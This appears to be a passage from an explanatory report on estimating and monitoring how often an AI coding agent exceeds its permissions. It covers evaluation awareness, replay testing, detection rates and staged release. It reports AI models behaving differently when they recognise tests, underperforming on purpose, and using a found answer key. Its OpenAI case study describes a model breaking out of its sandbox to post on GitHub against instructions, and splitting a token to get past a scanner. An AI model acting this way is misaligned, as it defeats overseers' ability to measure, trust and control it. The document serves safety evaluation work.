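P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B)·P(D | B),

summed over the possible draft outcomes. The review study provides only P(Z | D), averaged over both systems. That would be enough if the benchmark score gave no further information about the review once the draft outcome was known, but here it does.

The coding agent's developer could make the same mistake when estimating how often a forbidden action gets past the scaffold. It might multiply the agent's rate of attempted violations by the share of forbidden commands that the scaffold missed in a separate test. If the developer's engineers wrote those commands, the agent's own attempts may take forms that the scaffold catches less often. The developer should instead measure how many of the agent's actual attempts the scaffold blocks.

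Direct evidence can make the chain unnecessary. If the hospital tests the complete agent on a good sample of its own jobs, it doesn't need to know whether a coding benchmark predicts the result. Reynolds calls this "replacement". The hospital's study supports using the agent there, but it doesn't confirm the benchmark, because a test of one agent can't show whether agents with higher scores commit fewer violations.

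### Carrying a causal effect to a new setting

The hospital may want an estimate before it has run any jobs. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed causal transportability, a theory of when experiments in one setting and observations in another are enough to calculate a causal effect in the second. Reynolds notes that the theory gives stronger formal results than a general comparison of studies, but for a narrower kind of claim.

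The theory begins with a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. The researcher then marks every variable that might behave differently in the new setting. Suppose the developer wants to know how much production credentials raise the violation rate. It believes that the hospital differs from the shops only in the length of its jobs, and that credentials don't affect length. Let x be whether a job has the credentials, y a violation and z the length of the job. The formula is then

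P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z)·P*(z),

summed over the job lengths. An asterisk marks the hospital's probabilities, and "do(x)" means that the experimenter sets x instead of merely observing it.

Suppose experiments at the shops show that credentials raise the violation rate by 0.1 percentage points in short jobs and 1 point in long ones. Short jobs make up 80 percent of jobs at the shops and 20 percent at the hospital, so the average effect is 0.28 points at the shops and 0.82 points at the hospital. The developer could calculate the hospital figure from the shop results and the hospital's mix of job lengths, without running the agent there.

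The calculation depends on the diagram being correct. If the hospital also writes its permissions files in a way that confuses the agent, the formula gives the wrong answer. The developer could correct this by adding the style of the files to z, but only if the shops' experiments included files in that style. The developer would also need a different formula if credentials affected the length of the job, for instance because the agent did extra checks when it had them.

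To draw the diagram, the developer has to know which features affect the agent's behaviour, and the internal features of a learned model make that hard. Controlled changes to test jobs can identify some of the features that affect behaviour. The developer can then use the formula to predict the results for several held-out customers and compare the predictions with what the agent does. If the predictions are far off, the diagram is missing something, and the hospital needs its own tests.

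## When the model can tell a test from a deployment

The coding agent's developer can vary the length, tools and industry of its test jobs, but they are all still tests, unlike the jobs customers will assign. If the agent can tell the difference and behaves better when it notices a test, a clean test record is evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

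Suppose the agent treats a share r_T of test jobs as tests and a share r_D of customers' jobs as tests. Let a be its violation rate in jobs it treats as tests, and b its rate in jobs it treats as real. Then

h(T) = r_T·a + (1 − r_T)·b  and  h(D) = r_D·a + (1 − r_D)·b.

In this invented example, the agent treats 98 percent of test jobs and 5 percent of customers' jobs as tests. It commits no violations when it thinks it is in a test, and commits one in 5 percent of the jobs it doesn't think are tests. Its violation rate is therefore 0.02 × 5 percent, or 0.1 percent, in the tests and 0.95 × 5 percent, or 4.75 percent, in real use. At 200,000 customer jobs a month, that is 9,500 violations, compared with the 200 expected from the test rate. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.1 percent more precisely.

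A clean record is also weaker evidence when the agent can recognise tests. Of 3,000 clean tests, only about 60 show how the agent behaves when it takes a job to be real, so the 95 percent upper bound for such jobs is 4.9 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The developer could run 150,000 tests to get 3,000 informative ones, but this would not work if the agent recognised every test, or if the tests it failed to recognise differed from customers' jobs in other ways.

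How far this applies to real models depends on whether they can recognise a test, whether they do so without being asked, and whether they then behave differently.

### Recognising a test when asked

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two kinds apart. It scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

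These scores depend partly on the method. A set of questions that worked well on one model lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08. The source of the real records also mattered. All six models in one comparison rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A developer comparing two versions of its agent could mistake either effect for a change in awareness.

Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation between tests and real use when they gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the records from each conventional test suite as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Li and colleagues' records of real use included many coding sessions, which may be harder to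 tell from tests than ordinary chats are.

Uuk and colleagues were more sceptical about situational awareness, a model's broader ability to identify what it is and what circumstances it is in. They rated it "weakly implausible" for models up to mid-2025, partly because a model can answer questions about itself from memorised text. GPT-5.2, a later model, recognised two private test sets almost as reliably as the public ones, so memorised benchmarks can't fully explain its results.

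### Noticing without being asked

Asking a model to sort records doesn't show whether it recognised a test while working on it, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore also look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They also searched for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the task.

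| Source of GPT-5.2's work | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
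| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every scheming test when asked, but mentioned being in one only about a quarter of the time. Either it often didn't consider whether it was being tested, or it recognized the test and didn't write that down.

A model can become more aware of being tested during training that isn't meant to teach this. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, studied an experimental stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The stage aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment exercises. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that o3 voiced awareness in 2 percent of alignment tests early in this stage and 20.6 percent later. Metagaming also increased in tests where the model's reasoning didn't get longer,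 so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* puts awareness of being tested at 14 percent for GPT-5, which also reasoned about grading in 48 percent of samples. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a figure of about 9 percent for one alignment test. Anthropic describes voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. The tests and scoring differ, so these percentages can't be used to rank the models or establish a trend.

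An outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, identifies the evaluator as Apollo and the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

A model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on its awareness of being tested. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always verbalise this awareness. In each of six open-weight models, Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to an honesty test showed no awareness. The direction also barely predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test. But test prompts and real ones also differ in style,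 so the direction may partly track that.

*The Evaluation Differential* reports that Anthropic found a similar gap using another method of reading a model's internal activity. Signs of test recognition appeared in about 26 percent of problems from one coding benchmark and 16 percent of cases in a test for destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of the real conversations studied.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

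The most direct evidence comes from experiments that raise or lower a model's awareness of being tested. In their 2025 work, OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that the training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also increased the models' awareness of their situation. Covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models' awareness and might not appear in real use.

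Anthropic got a similar result by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 (altering its internal activity while it runs). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering against voiced awareness of being tested made misaligned actions more likely in some honeypots (tests designed to tempt a model to misbehave).

Other experiments found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being in a test changed their answers slightly at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models, only five of which had a compliance gap above 1 percent. A compliance gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it is not. The effect could still be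 large in a few models. A model may also still recognize a test after a sentence about it is deleted.

Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour worse. In one test, o3 encountered information that a high score would prevent its deployment, which creates an incentive to underperform on purpose. Between the end of the experimental stage and release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Recognition can also inflate a score. Claude Opus 4.6 identified its task as a web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

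A large improvement can be equally hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify safety logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent over the same period, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned to stop writing its metagaming down. The coding agent's developer would have the same difficulty if violations disappeared after it trained the agent on its own tests.

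### Which claims survive

*The Evaluation Differential* measures the gap as the violation rate in test-like conditions minus the rate in deployment-like conditions, on the same tasks. In the invented example, the gap is 0.1% − 4.75%, or −4.65 percentage points. An overall average can't reveal this gap. If the two conditions are equally common, an agent that always violates its permissions in one and never in the other has the same average as an agent that violates them half the time in both.

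The paper sorts safety claims into four types by how well they hold up despite such a gap. The examples here apply those types to the coding agent.

| Type | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The claim is that something can happen, or it sets an upper limit and the test conditions made violations more likely than real use does | "The agent can delete a production table" stays true once a test has shown it |
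| Degraded | The claim states how often something happens, and the rate differs between the two conditions | "The agent oversteps in 0.1 percent of jobs" holds for the tests and only constrains the rate in use |
| Inverted | The claim sets a limit that the tests meet and real use exceeds | "At most one violation in 370 jobs" is true at 0.1 percent and false at 4.75 percent |
| Undetermined | Nobody can estimate the gap | A claim based on a task that exists only as a test |

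The paper also ranks four kinds of evidence about the gap. Differences in behaviour rank first, because safety claims concern behaviour and outsiders can measure it through ordinary access. The model's statements that it recognises a test rank second, and internal signs of recognition rank third. The fourth kind comes from removing cues one at a time to identify which ones cause the difference. For example, the coding agent's developer could rename a suspicious file, run the job again and see whether violations become more common.

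In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test prompted by that incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. This result is close to the coding agent's safety claim. But if Astra recognises this test as often as Apollo found it recognised Apollo's own tests, the zero rate is not enough to determine how often Astra would go beyond its target in deployment. OpenAI says in the system card that readers should consider the absence of failures together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

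### More realistic tests

Many cues are easy to remove. A developer can replace exam-style questions with ordinary requests, and fill an empty test folder with the clutter of a real project. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the environment from cues in the task. To tell the two apart, the UK AI Security Institute compared its tests with records of its own staff using a coding agent.

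Some tasks may unavoidably hint that they are tests. If models rarely do a certain kind of high-stakes work in real use, a request for it is suspicious however realistic the setting. This is less of a problem for the coding agent, because rewriting a billing script is an everyday job. Its developer can make the riskiest test jobs look ordinary, which may not be possible when testing for sabotage of AI research.

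The developer can check whether the changes worked by asking the agent to sort test jobs from real ones. Human reviewers aren't enough, since a model may detect differences that people miss. Li and colleagues treat the result of direct questioning as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

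### Replaying real traffic

OpenAI's production evaluations, which replay the openings of real conversations, avoid most artificial cues. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones, but it was continuing its own earlier conversations. Before release, a developer has only conversations with an older model, whose style might reveal the replay. Li and colleagues had models regenerate up to the last nine messages of a conversation, but differences due to the original model remained.

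A developer can also check replay's forecasts after release. Across three releases, Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a prohibited kind of content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12, compared with seven for OpenAI's collection of challenging prompts. Those prompts also come from real traffic, but OpenAI chose them for difficulty, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* states that their error rates don't represent average use.

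For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but 35.2 occurred. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to fixable differences between the replay software and the real service.

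Agents are harder to replay because their actions have consequences. Testing an agent on a customer's live database could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a matching copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent without this help. Random guessing would give 50 percent, though a more capable agent might still notice the simulation.

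The comparison of Astra with Sol on 54,218 tasks was a simulation of this kind. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was based on internal coding work. Astra also did better in this comparison, which makes its improvement in the scope test more believable, because a replay of ordinary work is harder for a model to recognise as a test than an impossible task is. But replayed work seldom gives the model a strong temptation to misbehave, so the developer still needs tests designed for rare dangers.

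### Reading and altering internal signs

A developer with access to the model's weights can measure signs that the model recognized the test in each test job, and report violations separately for jobs where those signs are weak. If violations are more common in those jobs, the overall test rate is probably lower than the rate in deployment. But the model may recognize a test without changing its behavior, and weak signs may mean only that the measurement failed.

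The developer can test the effect directly by steering the model, which means running the same jobs with the internal signal pushed towards "real use" and counting violations again. Researchers have checked this approach on a model trained to add certain annotations to its code only when it recognised a test. Steering it towards deployment made the annotations less common. However, the researchers already knew what their model did differently under test, which the coding agent's developer wouldn't know.

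Strong steering can also damage a model. Some of Heidari and colleagues' steered models produced empty or degraded responses. If violations rise after steering, the agent may have been hiding its usual behaviour, or the steering may have damaged it. The developer should therefore steer by the same amount in random directions and check whether violations rise as much.

Training a model not to show these signs would be risky. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against written reasoning or internal detectors may teach the model to avoid detection, leaving the developer unable to measure a problem that still exists.

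Observing the agent in customers' jobs removes the need to imitate those jobs, but the agent may still behave better when it thinks someone is monitoring it.

### When a supposed test is live

The opposite mistake is to treat real work as a test. When asked to classify real conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.38 percent of them as tests, often because users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly if it treats its actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

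Suppose the coding agent oversteps in 2 percent of jobs it takes for tests and 0.01 percent of the rest. If it takes 5 percent of customers' jobs for tests, its violation rate in use is 0.05 × 2 percent + 0.95 × 0.01 percent, or about 0.11 percent, which is about 11 times the limit in its safety claim. The developer's own tests would show a rate near 2 percent, so they would overestimate the rate in use.

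The people running a test can also be wrong about what it is connected to. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real systems. It doesn't matter to the owner of such a system whether the model believed it was in a simulation. The coding agent's developer should count any action outside the agent's permissions as a violation, whatever the agent believed, because customers can't control what it believes about their jobs.

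The coding agent's safety claim wouldn't cover such an accident. Its reference class is the jobs that customers start through the scaffold, and a developer's test may run without the scaffold's permission checks. The developer needs a separate claim about its test environment, stating which networks and credentials the agent can reach and who can stop a run. It should check those limits with ordinary software before the agent starts. The check matters more when the test is realistic, because a convincing server address might be someone's real server.

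## Checking the claim against real use and revising it

Customers run 200,000 jobs a month with the coding agent, about 60 times as many as the developer's tests, and these jobs are the target distribution itself. But they weren't designed to expose violations, and nobody checks every one, so what the developer learns depends on what it records and how well it searches those records for violations.

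### Logging the scope

The claim covers jobs with certain settings, so the log has to record those settings: the configuration that ran, the time limit, the credentials, the language of the instructions and whether anyone was available during the job. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar log for automated cars, in which each entry gives the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. An assessor can then select the entries for one type of operation, such as version 5.2 at city junctions with traffic lights, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres per second. A decision at 15.1 metres per second belongs to another type and isn't counted.

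Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who is trying to be conservative can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if a log records that a car's safety monitor made a mistake but not whether the car braked needlessly or missed a danger. The coding agent's log should likewise record forbidden commands separately from false alarms.

Interventions also leave a gap in the record. If a car brakes and the outcome is safe, that doesn't show that the car needed to brake. If a monitor stops the coding agent halfway through a job, nobody learns what the agent would have done next unless the developer reruns the job on a copy without the interruption.

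The scaffold rejects jobs that break the rules it can check, but it misses other out-of-scope jobs, such as those with instructions in French or a request to tidy a sales team's contacts. A classifier that reads job descriptions can look for these. Suppose 500 of the month's jobs are out of scope, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the 199,500 ordinary jobs. It flags 450 jobs correctly and 1,995 wrongly. Blocking every flagged job would mostly affect customers who had done nothing unusual, so the developer is better off having a person read a sample.

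Jobs that the claim turns out not to cover shouldn't count towards a clean record, but the developer still has to investigate any violations they contain. If many customers write in French, which the claim doesn't cover, the developer can either test French jobs and widen the claim or have the scaffold block them.

### When the mix of use changes

The developer expected production jobs to make up 5 percent of use. Suppose a few large customers join and the share rises to 20 percent. The original tests, with 30 production jobs among 3,330, now give a very different result.

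| | Production jobs at 5% of use | Production jobs at 20% of use |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for production jobs | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Upper bound for all jobs | 0.48% | 1.9% |
| Possible violations a month | 950 | 3,800 |

The agent and the test results are the same in both columns. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) shows how to adjust a bound when the actual mix of use differs from the tested one. The developer can do this every month, since the log gives the exact share of each stratum.

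A change inside a stratum is harder to spot. Suppose the agent oversteps in one in 50,000 supervised production jobs and one in 2,000 unattended ones. If a tenth of production jobs run unattended, the stratum's rate is about one in 15,000, which is within the limit. If customers come to trust the agent and let it run unattended on 60 percent of these jobs, the rate rises to about one in 3,200, even if production jobs remain the same share of all jobs. The developer should therefore track combinations of settings as well as the three strata. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles, keeps a separate failure probability for each situation and updates it with data from the field.

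### What a clean month shows

Suppose the developer's monitor, software that reads the agent's logs, finds no violations in a month. If the monitor catches a share d of violations, the zero-failure bound for N jobs becomes about 3/(N × d). With 200,000 jobs and d = 0.5, the bound is 0.003 percent, or about one violation in 33,000 jobs. As before, this assumes that jobs are independent.

The claim sets a limit for each stratum, so the developer also has to do the calculation separately for each.

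| Stratum | Jobs in the month | Upper bound with d = 0.5 | Clean months needed to support one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short supervised tasks | 140,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4 |
| Unattended jobs | 50,000 | 1 in 8,300 | 1.2 |
| Jobs with production credentials | 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 6 |

The claim expires six months after release, just as the developer would finish confirming it for production jobs. If production jobs grew to 20 percent of use, confirmation would take only six weeks, but four times as many of these jobs would run each month before anyone had confirmed the rate.

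All these figures depend on d, which the developer doesn't know. The bound for all jobs is one in 6,700 if d is 0.1 and one in 670 if d is 0.01. If d is 0, the monitor catches nothing, so a record with no detected failures gives no bound.

To estimate d, the developer can plant violations in copies of real logs and see how many the monitor finds. If it finds 20 of 40, the 95 percent lower limit on d is about 0.36, and the bound for all jobs weakens from one in 33,000 to one in 24,000. The new bound combines two 95 percent limits, so its guaranteed confidence is only 90 percent. Planted violations, like deliberately trained faults, may also be easier to find than real ones.

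Kirgis and colleagues advise anyone searching logs for a rare event, such as a coding agent deleting a database, to focus on not missing any cases. A person can quickly dismiss a few false alarms, but a missed deletion stays in the record as a job without problems.

### Deciding in advance what narrows the claim

The developer will be tempted to attribute a violation to chance, and sometimes that will be correct. If the true rate is one violation in 10,000 jobs, the production stratum averages one violation a month, and the monitor catches half of all violations. One detected violation in a month is therefore weak evidence that the rate is too high. Three or more would be stronger evidence, because at that rate the monitor would detect that many in only 1.4 percent of months.

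A rule that narrows the claim after three detected violations in a month would quickly catch a violation rate far above the limit. It would apply in 88 percent of months if the true rate were ten times the limit, but in only 19 percent if it were three times the limit. The threshold also has to rise as the agent is used more. With 40,000 production jobs a month, an agent exactly at its limit would reach three detected violations in about a third of months, so the developer would need to raise the threshold to six.

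The developer could publish rules like the following, invented for this example, before release.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Production jobs exceed 10% of use | Recalculate the overall bound and run more production tests |
| Three detected violations in a month among production jobs (six if they reach 40,000 a month) | Exclude production jobs from the claim until new tests support it |
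| One violation that destroys or exposes a customer's data | Stop all production jobs the same day |
| Out-of-scope jobs exceed 1% of use | Block them or test them |
| The monitor catches fewer than half of planted violations | Recalculate every bound that relies on it |

Mukundan and colleagues list four possible responses when the evidence no longer supports a claim: narrowing the permitted use, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim, or reviewing decisions that relied on it. The review is easy to forget. If the developer removes production jobs from the claim in May, customers who relied on it in April need to know so that they can check what the agent did to their databases.

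### Miles driven and "proven in use"

Safety engineers also make "proven in use" arguments, in which they infer from a long enough operating record that software is reliable. Standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and EN 50129 for railway signalling include such arguments (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Ladkin (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, states two assumptions behind them: future inputs have the same distribution as those in the record, and the operators detected every failure. For the coding agent, the second assumption means that d is 1.

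Some harms are too rare for this approach. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States has 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same zero-failure calculation, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

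The coding agent's limit is more like the injury rate, since customers run enough jobs to test it within months. A claim that the agent destroys a company's entire system in fewer than one in 100 million jobs would be more like the death rate. Even with a perfect monitor, supporting that claim would take 300 million jobs without such a failure, or 125 years at the current pace.

Zhao and colleagues responded to the RAND calculation by including what engineers know before a car reaches the road. If an assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target, 69 million miles without a death are enough. Driving that far would still take the same 100 cars about three years, and someone has to justify the 90 percent. Evidence about an AI agent's tendencies before release is usually much weaker, for the same reasons that its tests are hard to extend.

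### A larger scope needs its own record

A long record provides little evidence about conditions it doesn't include. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 while running guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* points out that the software's inputs in the new environment didn't overlap with those in the old one. Similarly, a year of jobs without violations at shops doesn't establish an upper limit on violations at hospitals.

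Releasing the agent in stages lets the developer build a record for new conditions while limiting the harm if the agent fails. Suppose the developer starts with its 30 clean production tests and allows production jobs in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the monitor finds no violations. With d = 0.5, each clean job counts as half a test.

| Stage | Production jobs admitted | Upper bound at the start | Expected violations if the rate equals the bound |
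|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 9.5% | 29 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.7% | 33 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.25% | 25 |

If the violation rate were 9.5 percent, admitting all 10,000 jobs at once would lead to about 950 violations. With staged admission, the monitor would find about 14 violations in the first stage and the developer would stop. This calculation holds only if the early jobs are like the later ones. If the first 300 come from volunteers, who may not be typical, the developer has to start again with a small stage when it admits other customers.

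*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how far a record without failures justifies expansion when even one failure would be unacceptable. Its simplest method requires a starting probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. The absence of such faults isn't credible for a language model, but it may be for a simple safety check, such as the scaffold's check that blocks forbidden commands.

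Let s be the chance that a faulty check would have got through the past record without a failure. If the next period has k times as many jobs as the record, the chance that it is also free of failures is

[P + (1 − P)·s^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)·s].

Nobody knows s, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. If P is 92 percent, 10,000 production jobs without a forbidden command getting through support 95 percent confidence that none will get through in the next 50,000. Those 50,000 jobs would take five months at 10,000 a month, or about five weeks if production grows to 40,000 a month.

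The record adds little confidence when the planned expansion is large. To be 95 percent confident about 100 times as many jobs as in the record, the developer would have to start out about 95 percent confident. The method also requires the system and how people use it to stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. A single failure would remove all the confidence the record had built up.

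Gradual growth preserves more of that confidence. In one of their examples, five vehicles run safely for two years before production begins. If production starts at ten vehicles a month, the period for which the record supports 95 percent confidence falls to 10 months. If production starts at three a month for the first year, the period stays at or above about 15 months.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

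OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release that revealed problems earlier tests had missed. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a general-purpose model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős.

OpenAI's evaluations before deployment didn't capture the behaviour that followed. The company explains that evaluations intended for models that work for shorter periods can miss what a persistent model does. Many safety controls could miss it too, because they judged one action at a time. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran, so there was no sign of the later behaviour in their record.

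In one case, staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, and to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a code that grants access. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. The scanner's success on ordinary tokens would have been a poor estimate of d, because the model changed its behaviour to avoid detection.

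OpenAI paused internal access. It built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of each session and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When it does, the user decides whether to continue.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access. When it published the report on 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it knew of no serious circumvention since restoring access.

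This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work on the problems OpenAI had already found, but weaker evidence about new ones, since OpenAI had used the same incidents to design the safeguards. The model also doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The severity ratings matter too. In one of the missed cases, the model connected to other machines under its user's control without good reason and tried to connect to some belonging to other employees. That would count as a violation under the coding agent's claim if the permissions didn't allow it.

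OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the model did after access resumed or what share of violations the monitor catches, so the weeks without a detected violation don't bound the violation rate. If the monitor catches half of violations (d = 0.5), the rate could be as high as about 6 percent after 100 tasks with no detections, or 0.06 percent after 10,000. The result also applies only to limited internal access, not to other contexts such as the cyber evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

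### What staged release costs

OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. For the coding agent, a false alarm during a supervised task might delay a customer by a minute. During an overnight job, nobody is there to tell the agent to continue after a false alarm, so the customer loses the night's work. A monitor that reads entire sessions also reads the customer's code, which some customers won't accept.

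The developer has to pay for the monitoring and for people to review what it flags. The developer also gives up income from customers it hasn't admitted, while a competitor may admit them immediately. First-stage customers bear the most risk, so they should know they are part of a trial and have backups that the agent can't reach.

Even a small release can cause harm that a pause doesn't undo. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. If the post had contained a customer's password, closing it would have been too late to keep the password private.

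For the coding agent, the early stages still seem worthwhile. The first two admit 2,300 production jobs, about a week of normal demand, and reduce the upper bound from 9.5 percent to 0.25 percent. The developer might extend each stage by a few weeks, since a customer may not immediately notice that the agent has changed a setting.

Waiting for enough evidence to support the full limit is much harder to justify, because it would take about six months of production jobs at normal volume. The developer could instead claim a rate of at most one violation in 1,700 production jobs after the first full month without a violation, then lower the claimed rate as more jobs come in.
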